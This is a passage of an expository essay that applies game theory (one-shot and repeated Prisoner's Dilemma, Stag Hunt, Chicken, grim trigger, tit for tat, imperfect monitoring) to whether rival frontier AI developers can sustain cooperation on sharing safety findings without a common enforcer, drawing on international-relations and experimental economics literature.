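# Cooperation among AI developers without a common enforcer: repeated games and relative gains

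## The Prisoner's Dilemma, similar games, and the lack of an enforcer

Cooperation without a common enforcer means making and keeping agreements when no authority can punish every party for a breach. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy and have studied it mainly among states. Economists study a similar condition among firms that cannot enforce their agreements in court. The same analysis bears on frontier AI, the building of the most capable AI systems, where a few companies and states compete but might still gain from sharing safety research, sharing compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run) or slowing down together. The models used in this analysis come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

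Consider two developers, A and B, each a company or state that builds frontier AI systems and is modeled as a single decision-maker. While testing its own systems, each has found a different fault, which the other's systems probably share, and a way to repair it. Each must decide whether to send its finding to the other without knowing what the other will do. A developer benefits a good deal from receiving a repair. Sending one has drawbacks, because the write-up takes staff time and reveals something about how the sender's systems work, and the rival's product improves. Suppose the results, in points of whatever the developers care about, are as follows.

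| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A withholds | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which sharing is cooperation and withholding is defection. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same four numbers and gives their usual names: the temptation to defect (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any other numbers would produce the same dilemma as long as T > R > P > S.

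According to Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which had taken up game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the prison story that gives the game its name, to make it easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. In Amadae's version, two accomplices are held in separate cells. If one talks and the other stays silent, the talker goes free and the silent one serves ten years. If both talk, they serve five years each, and if neither does, they serve one year each.

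### Why both withhold

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Withholding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better reply to either move. If B shares with probability q, A gets 3q on average by sharing and 1 + 4q by withholding, so withholding is better by 1 + q, whatever the value of q. B's position is the same, so both withhold and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if they both shared.

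Better communication would not solve this problem. Suppose the two chief executives talk and each promises to share. If A believes the promise, q rises, and so does A's gain from withholding, which is 1 + q. Amadae makes the same point about the prisoners, each of whom defects even with a full guarantee that the other will cooperate.

Amadae's larger complaint is that the game leaves out some reasons people cooperate. Her examples are a commando who stays silent for honour and a team member who asks what is best for the pair, both of whom avoid the trap. One common reply is that the payoffs should already include everything a player cares about, so a developer whose managers would be ashamed to withhold does not really get 5. That reply works for shame, but less well for a motive like having given one's word, which Amadae thinks is not about outcomes at all. Weighing outcomes seems a fair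 starting assumption for a company that answers to investors or a state that answers for its citizens' security, though real organisations do sometimes keep promises at a loss.

### What an enforcer would change

Now suppose A and B can sign a contract that imposes a fine F for withholding, and a court will collect it. If the other developer shares, withholding now yields 5 − F instead of 5, so sharing is better when F is greater than T − R, which is 2. If the other withholds, withholding yields 1 − F, so sharing is better when F is greater than P − S, which is 1. With a fine of 3, A gets 3 by sharing and 2 by withholding if B shares, and 0 by sharing and −2 by withholding if B withholds, so sharing is dominant. Both developers share and neither pays the fine, because the fine only has to be credible. Each would also want to sign, since accepting a possible fine is how it gets the other's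 finding.

No court stands above states to enforce their agreements. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, starts from the observation that "no central authority imposes limits on the pursuit of sovereign interests". States cannot hand over final control of their own conduct, so they cannot guarantee their promises, and this can block a bargain that would benefit them all. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that the lack of an international sovereign makes it hard even for states content with the status quo to reach common goals.

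Companies are subject to courts, but courts may be unable to enforce this bargain. A judge cannot easily establish that A withheld a finding if A never disclosed that it existed. A promise to develop "no faster than is safe" may be too vague to enforce. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back at all, and courts generally do not enforce illegal agreements. If A and B are in different countries, each may have a government that can punish it, with no common enforcer able to punish both.

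Rivals without a common enforcer still have law, norms, reputations and ways to retaliate. A treaty, for example, is law even if no police force enforces it. Oye points out that under the same anarchy, states have fought wars, arms races and trade wars, but have also acted in concert, controlled arms and agreed to tariff truces. He asks why cooperation emerges in some of these cases and fails in others. Anarchy cannot explain the difference because it is present in all of them.

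Parties can also change their own payoffs. Oye lists several ways to do this. A government can publicise an agreement, which makes breaking it more damaging to itself, or station troops on an ally's exposed frontier, where they would be in danger if it broke its promise to defend the ally. Firms do something similar when they buy specialised equipment that is worthless if the partnership ends. If A and B each announced that they would share, and breaking that promise meant losing 3 points through reduced trust among customers and staff, the announcements would have the same effect as the fine of 3.

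This works only if both sides are bound. If only A binds itself to share, B does best by withholding, for a payoff of 5. Oye also notes that actions that limit what a state can gain by exploiting others often leave it more open to exploitation.

### Stag Hunt, Chicken and Deadlock

Everything so far depends on the order T > R > P > S. Three other orders describe situations that people often mistake for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

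| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The Stag Hunt is named after a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters surround a stag, and if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. The developers would be in a Stag Hunt if their two repairs worked well only in combination, so that each preferred to share provided the other did too. If q is the chance A gives to B sharing, A gets 4q on average by sharing and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, by withholding, so it should share if q is above two thirds. The developers therefore need no penalty to cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will share. One of Amadae's prisoners, the "assurance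 seeker", would stay silent if sure of his partner and talks only from fear, so he is in a Stag Hunt whatever the police have offered him.

The telephone call helps more in this game, though perhaps less than one would hope. A developer that plans to withhold still gets more if the other shares (3 rather than 2), so it has reason to promise to share, as an honest developer would.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Mutual defection is now the worst result for both. The developers would be playing this game if leaving both faults unrepaired risked an accident so bad that each would rather give its repair away for nothing. If q is the chance that B will share, A gets 1 + 2q by sharing and 5q by withholding, so A should share only if it thinks q is below one third. Each side would like to convince the other that it will never give way. They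 cooperate only if both fear mutual defection more than they hope that the other will give way. An enforcer can create this game by accident if it sets too small a fine. In the opening example, a fine of 1.5 for withholding changes the payoffs to T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 0 and P = −0.5, which is the order of Chicken.

In Deadlock, each side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oye's example is an arms race in which the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer racing to arms control. Two AI developers might be in the same position if each thinks its own secret is worth more than anything the other could share. There is no bargain for a court to enforce, and the two sides will cooperate only if at least one of them changes what it wants.

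Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma look the same from outside, because in both an observer sees two rivals that withhold. Oye therefore repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to check for Deadlock when there is conflict before asking why a common interest went unrealised. The same caution applies to apparent successes. Two developers that publish their safety work may each have wanted to publish anyway, a case Oye calls Harmony, and then their openness is no evidence that they overcame a temptation. Wagner goes further in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* and argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy. The numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 are therefore an assumption about A and B, and anyone who applies them to real developers has to argue for them.

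Fairly small changes in payoffs can also move the parties from one game to another. Oye credits Jervis with showing that a Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Stag Hunt when the gains from mutual cooperation rise relative to those from exploitation. In the opening example, raising R from 3 to 6 is enough, and A should then share if it thinks B is at least as likely to share as not. Oye writes that in a game played only once, only the order of the payoffs matters. That is right for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for Deadlock, where one move is better whatever the other side does, but it seems too strong for the Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt in the table and this new one have the same payoff order, but A needs to be two-thirds confident that B will share in the first and only one-half confident in the second.

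### Absolute and relative gains

So far each developer has cared only about its own points. Suppose a deal would leave you 3 points better off than no deal and your rival 4 points better off. Your absolute gain is 3, and your relative gain, which is your gain minus your rival's, is −1. You would sign if you cared only about absolute gains, but if you cared only about relative gains, you would refuse and prefer a deal that gave you only 2 points and your rival 1. Two rivals' relative gains always add up to zero, so no deal can improve both sides' relative positions.

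Realists, scholars who explain state behaviour mainly as a search for security under anarchy, think this second way of counting is common. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, by Grieco, Powell and Snidal, summarises the realist claim that cooperation is often impeded by the worry that others will benefit more. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979, in a passage reproduced in an Open University course text, that states pass up even large gains for both sides when each fears how the other will use its added strength, so the worry need not be envy. A developer might have the same fear if its rival could turn the 4 points into chips and staff and use them to win the next contest.

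Whether A and B can cooperate without an enforcer then depends on two questions. The first is when repetition can replace the enforcer. If A expects to want more of B's findings next year, losing them acts as a fine, which must outweigh the 2 points that A gains by withholding now. The second is whether rivalry over position, in which each developer also compares its gains with the other's, breaks a bargain that would hold if each counted only its own.

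## How repetition can make cooperation pay

Suppose that A and B find new faults every year, and so face the same choice each year, and that each learns what the other did last year before choosing again. Each can then answer a breach by withholding in later years. Whether that threat can replace the fine depends on how much later years count.

Game theorists measure this with the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1. A point next round is worth δ points now, and a point the round after is worth δ². Later points count for less partly because people are impatient and partly because there may be no later round. If A values a guaranteed point next year at 0.9 points today, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the exchange will still be running, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer treats δ as only the probability that the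 game continues. A game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 at δ = 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 10 at 0.9.

### Grim trigger and the critical discount factor

Suppose B uses a strategy known as grim trigger. It shares until A withholds once, and then it withholds forever. If A always shares, it gets R in every round, and the whole stream is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A withholds now, it gets T once. After that B never shares again, so the best A can do is to withhold too and get P in every later round, which is worth δP/(1 − δ). A therefore does at least as well by sharing when

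R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, δ*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.75, sharing is worth 12 points to A and withholding is worth 5 + 3 = 8. At δ = 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and withholding about 5.7, so the threat is too weak to deter withholding.

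B's threat is also credible. Once both sides are withholding, neither can gain by being the only one to resume sharing, so B has no reason to relent. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and a subgame perfect equilibrium if this remains true after every possible history, including a breach. Two developers using grim trigger are in a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least δ*.

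The formula also shows how changes in payoffs make cooperation harder or easier. If the temptation T rises from 5 to 9, δ* rises to 0.75. If the reward R rises from 3 to 4, δ* falls to 0.25. If P rises from 1 to 2, δ* rises to about 0.67, because a developer that does fairly well alone loses less if the exchange ends. S, the payoff for sharing with a rival that withholds, does not appear in the formula because the calculation assumes that A is certain B will share at the start.

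### Why tit for tat needs more patience

Grim trigger ends cooperation for good after a single breach. A player using tit for tat shares in the first round and then copies whatever the other side did last. Suppose B uses tit for tat and A withholds once before going back to sharing. A gets T in this round and S in the next, when B retaliates, and then both share again. Had A shared throughout, it would have had R in both rounds. So A prefers to share only if R + δR ≥ T + δS, or

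δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In the running example this is 2/3. Deterring A from withholding forever again takes a δ of at least δ*, so tit for tat works only if δ is at least the larger of the two numbers. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger would be enough to keep A sharing. Against tit for tat, however, A would do better by alternating between withholding and sharing, which is worth about 7.8 points, than by always sharing, which is worth 7.5.

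Tit for tat also has a credibility problem. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, note that two players using it are not in a subgame perfect equilibrium, except in special cases. Suppose that B has just withheld while A shared. If both now follow tit for tat, they will take turns retaliating, and A will get T, S, T, S and so on. If A overlooks the breach, both will share from then on. The threshold is the same as before, so A is willing to retaliate only if δ is at most 2/3. But the threat of retaliation deters a breach only if δ is at least 2/3. Except at exactly 2/3, either the threat is too weak to deter a breach or A would rather not carry it out. In practice governments and firms do retaliate when it hurts them, partly to protect a reputation, so I would not dismiss tit for tat for this reason.

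### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and tit for tat are two of infinitely many strategies. The folk theorem is the general result about what repetition makes possible, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong form of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

The theorem concerns average payoffs per round, calculated as the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ. A pair of averages is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes in the table produces it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest average the other player can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is P, because a developer can always withhold and get at least 1. The theorem applies to two players in an infinitely repeated game who observe each other's moves. For any feasible pair of averages that gives both players more than their minimax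 payoffs, some subgame perfect equilibrium yields that pair if the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Friedman with an earlier version in which players respond to any breach by returning to the equilibrium of the one-shot game. This version is enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is already the worst that either side can impose on the other.

Mutual sharing, with an average of 3 each, is therefore one possible equilibrium. In another, both share half the time, and for the other half B shares while A withholds, so A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. Developers can also cooperate in a limited way when δ is below δ*, by taking turns so that in each round one shares and the other withholds. The developer whose turn it is to share gets 0 now and 5 next round, compared with 1 in each round if the arrangement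 collapses. It will share if 5δ ≥ 1 + δ, which requires a δ of at least 0.25. Taking turns gives each developer an average of about 2.5. Sharing in every round becomes possible once δ reaches δ*.

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. If B will withhold no matter what A does, A can only lose by sharing, however patient it is. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, repeat the economist Jean Tirole's complaint that so many equilibria are "an embarrassment of riches". They also criticise the common assumption that players will settle on a cooperative equilibrium whenever one exists. The folk theorem doesn't support this assumption, because A cannot use it to work out which equilibrium B has in mind.

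### How much trust it takes to start

Suppose A thinks that B is using grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always withhold. At δ = 0.75, the total value to A of each of its two plans is as follows.

| | B uses grim trigger | B always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A uses grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| A always withholds | 8 | 4 |

On average, A gets 3 + 9p from grim trigger and 4 + 4p from always withholding. Starting with cooperation is the better plan if p is at least 0.2. I call this number the trust threshold, p*. The threshold is the same if B's cooperative strategy is tit for tat.

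The four totals are ordered like the payoffs in a Stag Hunt. So repetition has turned a game in which withholding was always better into one in which A wants to share if it is confident enough that B will.

In general, let G be what A gains by cooperating with a conditional cooperator instead of exploiting it, which is R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ). Let L be what A loses by sharing first with a rival that never shares, which is P − S. Then p* = L/(L + G). In the running example, p* is 1 when δ = δ*, so A would have to be certain that B is a conditional cooperator. As δ rises, p* falls to 0.5 at δ = 0.6, 0.2 at δ = 0.75 and about 0.06 at δ = 0.9.

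S affects the trust threshold, although it had no effect on δ*. Suppose sharing with a rival that withholds gives away something so valuable that S is −15 instead of 0. At δ = 0.75, the trust threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while δ* stays at 0.5. Oye writes that cooperation in repeated games becomes more likely as the gap between T and S narrows. His point about S makes sense only if players are uncertain about each other, as real rivals are.

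### The last-round problem

So far the game has had no known end. Suppose instead that both developers know the exchange will stop after ten rounds. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both withhold, as they would in a one-shot game. In the ninth, each knows that the other will withhold in the tenth whatever happens now, so both withhold then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that with a fixed last round, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. They add that in practice people seem likely to cooperate if the number of rounds is large, which the argument cannot explain.

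Uncertainty about when the game ends is one answer to this argument, which depends on the players knowing which round is last. If there is always a good enough chance of another round, they never know that a round is the last, and the grim-trigger calculation applies. Oye answers the objection this way for states, since governments generally do not know when they will deal with each other for the last time, so the possibility of future dealings affects every decision.

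Uncertainty about the rival can also restore cooperation, even when everybody knows which round is the last. Suppose there are ten rounds, no discounting, and a probability p that B is a conditional cooperator, who shares until A withholds. Otherwise B always withholds. A could plan to share through round nine, stopping early if B withholds, and to withhold in the tenth. Against a conditional cooperator, A gets 32 points from this plan, compared with 14 from always withholding. Against a B that never shares, A stops sharing after the first round and gets 9 points instead of 10. The sharing plan is therefore better on average if p is above 1/19. A calculating B then also has a reason to share in the early rounds, so that A keeps thinking it may be a conditional cooperator. Fudenberg and Maskin credit this idea to Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson. But they also show that varying the kind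 of irrationality that players suspect in each other, however small its probability, can reproduce every equilibrium payoff of the infinite game. Doubt about the rival therefore makes cooperation possible, but other outcomes remain reasonable predictions.

An AI race has a last-round problem if it has a finishing line. Suppose A and B expect that whoever first builds a certain system will gain a lead that ends the game, after which it will no longer need the other's findings. Oye's reply seems reasonable for tariffs and military budgets, but less so for rivals who can watch each other approach the line. If A's patience is 0.95 but it sees only an even chance of another round, its δ is 0.475, which is below δ*. Not knowing the exact date helps cooperation only while the line seems far off. If both foresee a date after which δ will be too low for any cooperation, the round before that date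 is in effect the last, and backward induction starts there.

Experiments give some support to the idea that cooperation depends on whether players know when the game will end. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games with a random ending to control games with a fixed number of rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that subjects cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. They describe a similar result for games in which one player must trust another with money, once subjects had gained experience. An experiment on contributions to a public good found no higher contributions under a random ending, though contributions fell more between the first round and the last when subjects knew which round was the last. Cooperation typically seems to collapse near the end of games with a known ending, but subjects do not usually reason all the way back to the first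 round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known tests of strategies for the repeated game are two computer tournaments whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1980. Entrants submitted strategies to play the game against one another, and tit for tat won both tournaments. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, 14 game theorists entered the first, which had a fixed number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries from game theorists and from people who answered announcements in magazines for users of small computers. It had a random ending with δ = 0.99654, for an expected length of about 289 rounds. *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) posed the problem as one of self-interested individuals who meet in pairs without a central authority.

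The victories that made tit for tat famous support less than people often claim. A strategy's score depends on which other strategies people enter, and Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that people may not use the strategies that perform well. Cooperation also requires very little trust at such a high δ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, p* is below 0.002, so an entrant risked almost nothing by cooperating first. Cooperating first is much riskier for two rivals who expect only a few more rounds. A player using tit for tat also never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It wins a tournament by doing well with many partners, which may not appeal to a developer whose aim is to stay ahead of one rival.

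### How people play in the laboratory

In most of the relevant experiments, subjects play for money, and a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. The experimenter sets the probability of continuing, which serves as δ, and tells it to the subjects. The first results were weak. In an experiment Roth and Murnighan published in 1978, 19% of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.105, about 30% when it was 0.5 and 36% when it was 0.895. But each subject played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, against a programmed opponent.

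Later experimenters let subjects play many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, so that the subjects could learn. Dal Bó found that cooperation was about four times as common at δ = 0.75 as in one-shot games. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects, 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, and 157,170 choices. They used a statistical model to estimate how many subjects would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. These payoffs are equivalent to those in the running example with T = 4 instead of 5, which makes δ* one third.

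| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh repeated game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The prospect of future rounds increases cooperation only modestly among beginners but substantially among experienced players. With experience, people seem to learn to defect when they expect few more rounds and to cooperate when they expect many.

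In the surveyed data, by the fifteenth repeated game, 17% of subjects cooperated in the first round when δ was below δ*, and so too low for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 53% when it was high enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium. Lasting cooperation therefore seems to require a δ of at least δ*, but this is clearly not sufficient, since nearly half of experienced subjects defected in the first round even above δ*.

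Trust accounts for much of the difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette sorted the same data by whether p* was above or below one half. When p* is below one half, cooperating is the better plan against a partner who is equally likely to be a conditional cooperator or a permanent defector. In the fifteenth game, 63% cooperated where p* was at most one half and 20% where it was higher. Where δ was above δ* but p* was above one half, cooperation was about as rare as in one-shot games. Where p* was below one half, cooperation was about 11 percentage points higher for each further 0.1 drop in p*. One group of subjects played the equivalent of the running example with S = −15 and δ = 0.75, for which p* is 0.8. Very few of them cooperated, although δ was well above δ*.

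Subjects' experience in earlier games also affected whether they cooperated. They were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had cooperated in the first round. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game that happened to last 15 rounds instead of 5, even though the odds of continuing had not changed. Researchers identified people's strategies from their choices or by asking them. In 15 of 17 cases, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for a majority. Few people cooperated unconditionally, and most of those who cooperated were willing to punish defection, as the theory requires.

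The pattern does not seem to depend on human psychology alone. Kasberger and colleagues had simple programs learn the game by trial and error. They found that the programs cooperated only when a cooperative equilibrium existed, and more often as p* fell. When they had ChatGPT play, however, δ and the payoffs made little difference to its play.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI developers. Dal Bó and Fréchette wrote or co-wrote 40% of the papers in their own survey, but they report that the main results hold in other researchers' data. A more serious problem is that the experimental subjects knew the payoffs and δ exactly, saw every move, and had many fresh starts in which to learn. Two developers have one relationship and may not get another, so they resemble subjects in their first repeated game, where a longer future raised cooperation by only about 13 percentage points.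 But the developers' managers have experience of long relationships with suppliers, partners and competitors, and far more reason than a laboratory subject to think the decision through.

### Repetition among states

Oye's 1985 article introduced a collection of essays that applied these ideas to relations among states, including the origins of the First World War, arms races, trade wars and the monetary conflicts of the 1930s. Oye gives three conditions for a situation to count as repeated: the parties must expect to go on dealing with each other, the payoffs must stay roughly the same from round to round, and the future must matter enough. He thinks states nearly always meet the first condition but often fail the second. Two states that adjust their military budgets each year are in something like a repeated game, because one year's budget leaves next year's choices much as they were. A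 surprise attack, when attackers have the advantage, is closer to a single play because it greatly changes the choices that follow. On the third condition, political leaders in their final term are likely to discount the future more than those who expect to stay.

By the same test, a yearly exchange of safety findings looks like a repeated game. Handing over the design of a new and much more capable system may not be one, if the recipient could use it to change what both sides can do afterwards.

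Repetition does not help in every game. In Chicken, as Oye explains, a driver may refuse to swerve now to gain a reputation that will make the other driver swerve later. A credible policy of tit for tat can offset this, because each driver then expects refusing to swerve to lead to more collisions. But an organisation can only follow tit for tat if it can change course when its rival does. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a rival's restraint, and that leaders may find it easier to win domestic support for one unvarying policy. An AI company could have the same trouble if it had to stop and restart a research exchange each time its rival did.

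In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the collection's closing essay, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) accept that mutual interest, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players explain much of the variation in cooperation. They argue that whether reciprocity works also depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions within which governments negotiate, and that perceptions are often decisive.

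Linking issues can create cooperation that neither issue would support alone. Suppose A and B exchange both safety research and compute, and δ is 0.5, so that a loss repeated in every later round counts as much as a single loss of the same size today. A would immediately gain 3 points by cheating on research and 1 by cheating on compute. For B, these gains are reversed. If either exchange ended, each developer would lose 2.5 points in every later round. If the exchanges are separate, A cheats on research and B cheats on compute, since 3 is more than 2.5. If a breach of either one ends both, a developer gains at most 4 points by cheating and loses 5, so both exchanges hold. Conitzer describes a similar case, in which players who cannot sustain cooperation in either of two committees alone can sustain it across both if each player chairs one.

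The parties can also divide a large exchange into smaller ones. Oye refers readers to Thomas Schelling and Axelrod for this method. Suppose A and B exchange findings once a year and δ is 0.4 from one year to the next, below δ*. If they exchange a quarter as much every three months, all four payoffs shrink in proportion, so δ* stays at 0.5, but the discount factor from one exchange to the next rises to about 0.8. Sharing can now be an equilibrium, although neither developer has become more patient. This works only if each can find out within three months whether the other has withheld anything.

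## Late, mistaken and missing detection of a breach

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that each developer correctly sees the other's last move before making its next one. Suppose instead that A and B exchange findings every three months, but each needs a year to discover that the other has withheld something. B can say that it found nothing this quarter, and A may not know better until B's next product contains a repair that B never mentioned. A may also wrongly conclude that B is cheating when B really did find nothing. And if B uses a repair it has withheld only in a model that it keeps inside the company, A may never learn of the breach.

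### Delay

Let L now stand for the detection lag, the number of rounds between a breach and the first round in which the other side can respond to it. In the original grim-trigger calculation, L was 1. With a longer lag, a developer that starts withholding gets T for L rounds before it falls to P. Its total is T(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸP/(1 − δ), compared with R/(1 − δ) from sharing throughout. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging, sharing is at least as good when

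δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is still δ*, but now δ to the power L must be at least that large. The table gives the lowest δ that meets this condition in the running example, and the trust threshold at δ = 0.9 if both sides need L rounds to notice a breach.

| Detection lag (rounds) | Lowest δ for cooperation | Trust threshold at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
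| 4 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.94 | no level of trust is enough |

The trust threshold rises for two reasons. A developer that shares with a permanent withholder now loses a point in each of L rounds instead of one. It also gives up more by cooperating with a conditional cooperator, because it could have exploited that partner for L rounds. Delay can therefore make starting to cooperate a bad bet even when it is far too short to make cooperation impossible.

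Delay also undoes the benefit of dividing a yearly exchange into quarterly ones, which raised the discount factor between exchanges from 0.4 to about 0.8. If detection takes a year, L is 4, and 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.4 again, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Cooperation depends on how much the future is discounted between the breach and the response, however often the two sides meet in between.

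### Breaches that did not happen

Suppose both developers use tit for tat, and one year B mistakes a useful finding from A for a worthless one. B withholds the next year, and the two then take turns retaliating, just as they would after a real breach. Each averages a payoff of 2.5 instead of 3, and nothing in tit for tat stops the cycle.

A second mistake may end the cycle, but it is just as likely to turn it into mutual withholding. If both players misread sharing and withholding equally often, they eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the payoff table. Their average payoff is then 2.25, the same as if they both chose at random with equal odds. If mistakes are rarer, the players take longer to reach this average, but they still reach it.

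One remedy is a more generous version of tit for tat, which overlooks an apparent breach with some probability g. If g is 0.25, a single misreading leads to three retaliations on average before both sides share again. But generosity also makes real breaches cheaper. A developer that withholds once gains T − R immediately and loses R − S in the next round only if the other retaliates, so g can be at most

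1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)).

In the running example, this limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and 0.11 at δ = 0.75. At δ = 2/3 it is zero, so B must not overlook anything.

Another remedy is to retaliate only after two apparent breaches in a row. If B misreads 5% of A's moves, it will misread two given moves in a row only 0.25% of the time. But A can then withhold every other year without ever provoking a response. A averages about 4 this way and B about 1.5, and A would not prefer to share every year however patient it was. A strategy that delays retaliation therefore needs to keep a longer record, or at least be less predictable.

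Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies a similar problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to sell less to keep the price high. The firms have to enforce the agreement themselves, and each sees the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price may mean that a rival is secretly selling more, or only that customers are buying less. In the model, the firms keep to the agreement until the price falls below a certain level. They then compete freely for several periods before returning to the agreement.

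The threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable, so no firm cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to start the price war, because if they excused low prices as bad luck, each could sell more and attribute the low price to weak demand.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and each of the two developers can see whether the exchange had a poor year, but not what the other did. The chance of a poor year is 10% if both share and 60% if one withholds. After a poor year, both withhold for a fixed number of years and then resume sharing. Four years is long enough to deter cheating, but three is slightly too short. With four-year punishments, each developer averages about 2.5 points a year instead of 3, even though neither cheats. Grim trigger would also deter cheating, but the first poor year would end the exchange for good, lowering the average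 to about 2.1.

### Breaches that never come to light

Now suppose that there are no false alarms, but that each breach has only a probability m of ever coming to light. When it does, the other side responds in the next round by withholding forever. Withholding once gains T − R now. With probability m it costs R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Sharing is therefore at least as good when

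m ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

In the running example, the right-hand side is (1 − δ)/δ. The developers need to detect every breach if δ is 0.5, but only one in three if δ is 0.75 and one in nine if δ is 0.9. Patient rivals can therefore cooperate even if they miss most breaches, as long as they never mistake honest conduct for cheating.

Some agreements might survive without any monitoring of one side. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race between two states to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the game in favour of whoever reaches it first. Research before that point brings smaller benefits but can cause accidents that harm both states. The leader can offer a deal similar to the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it passes on an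 older one to the laggard, and in return the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It has to leave its discoveries unused to avoid giving itself away, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader never offers the deal. For others the laggard prefers to comply, such as when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely or damaging. It gets the leader's older discoveries anyway, and secret research would cost it money and risk an accident.

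In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader must hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. If the leader has a long run of bad luck, its lead may disappear and it will have nothing left to hand over. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends even if nobody cheated, as in Green and Porter's price wars. Stafford and Trager found numerically that such deals can still be equilibria, which is evidence that perfect monitoring is not always necessary. However, they did not estimate which parameter values describe real states, and in each version only one side can hide anything.

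### Information without enforcement

In the example of the poor years, better information helps both developers considerably. Suppose the chance of a poor year when both share falls from 10% to 2%, and nothing else changes. Three years of withholding are then enough to deter cheating without a common enforcer, and each developer's average rises from about 2.5 to 2.9.

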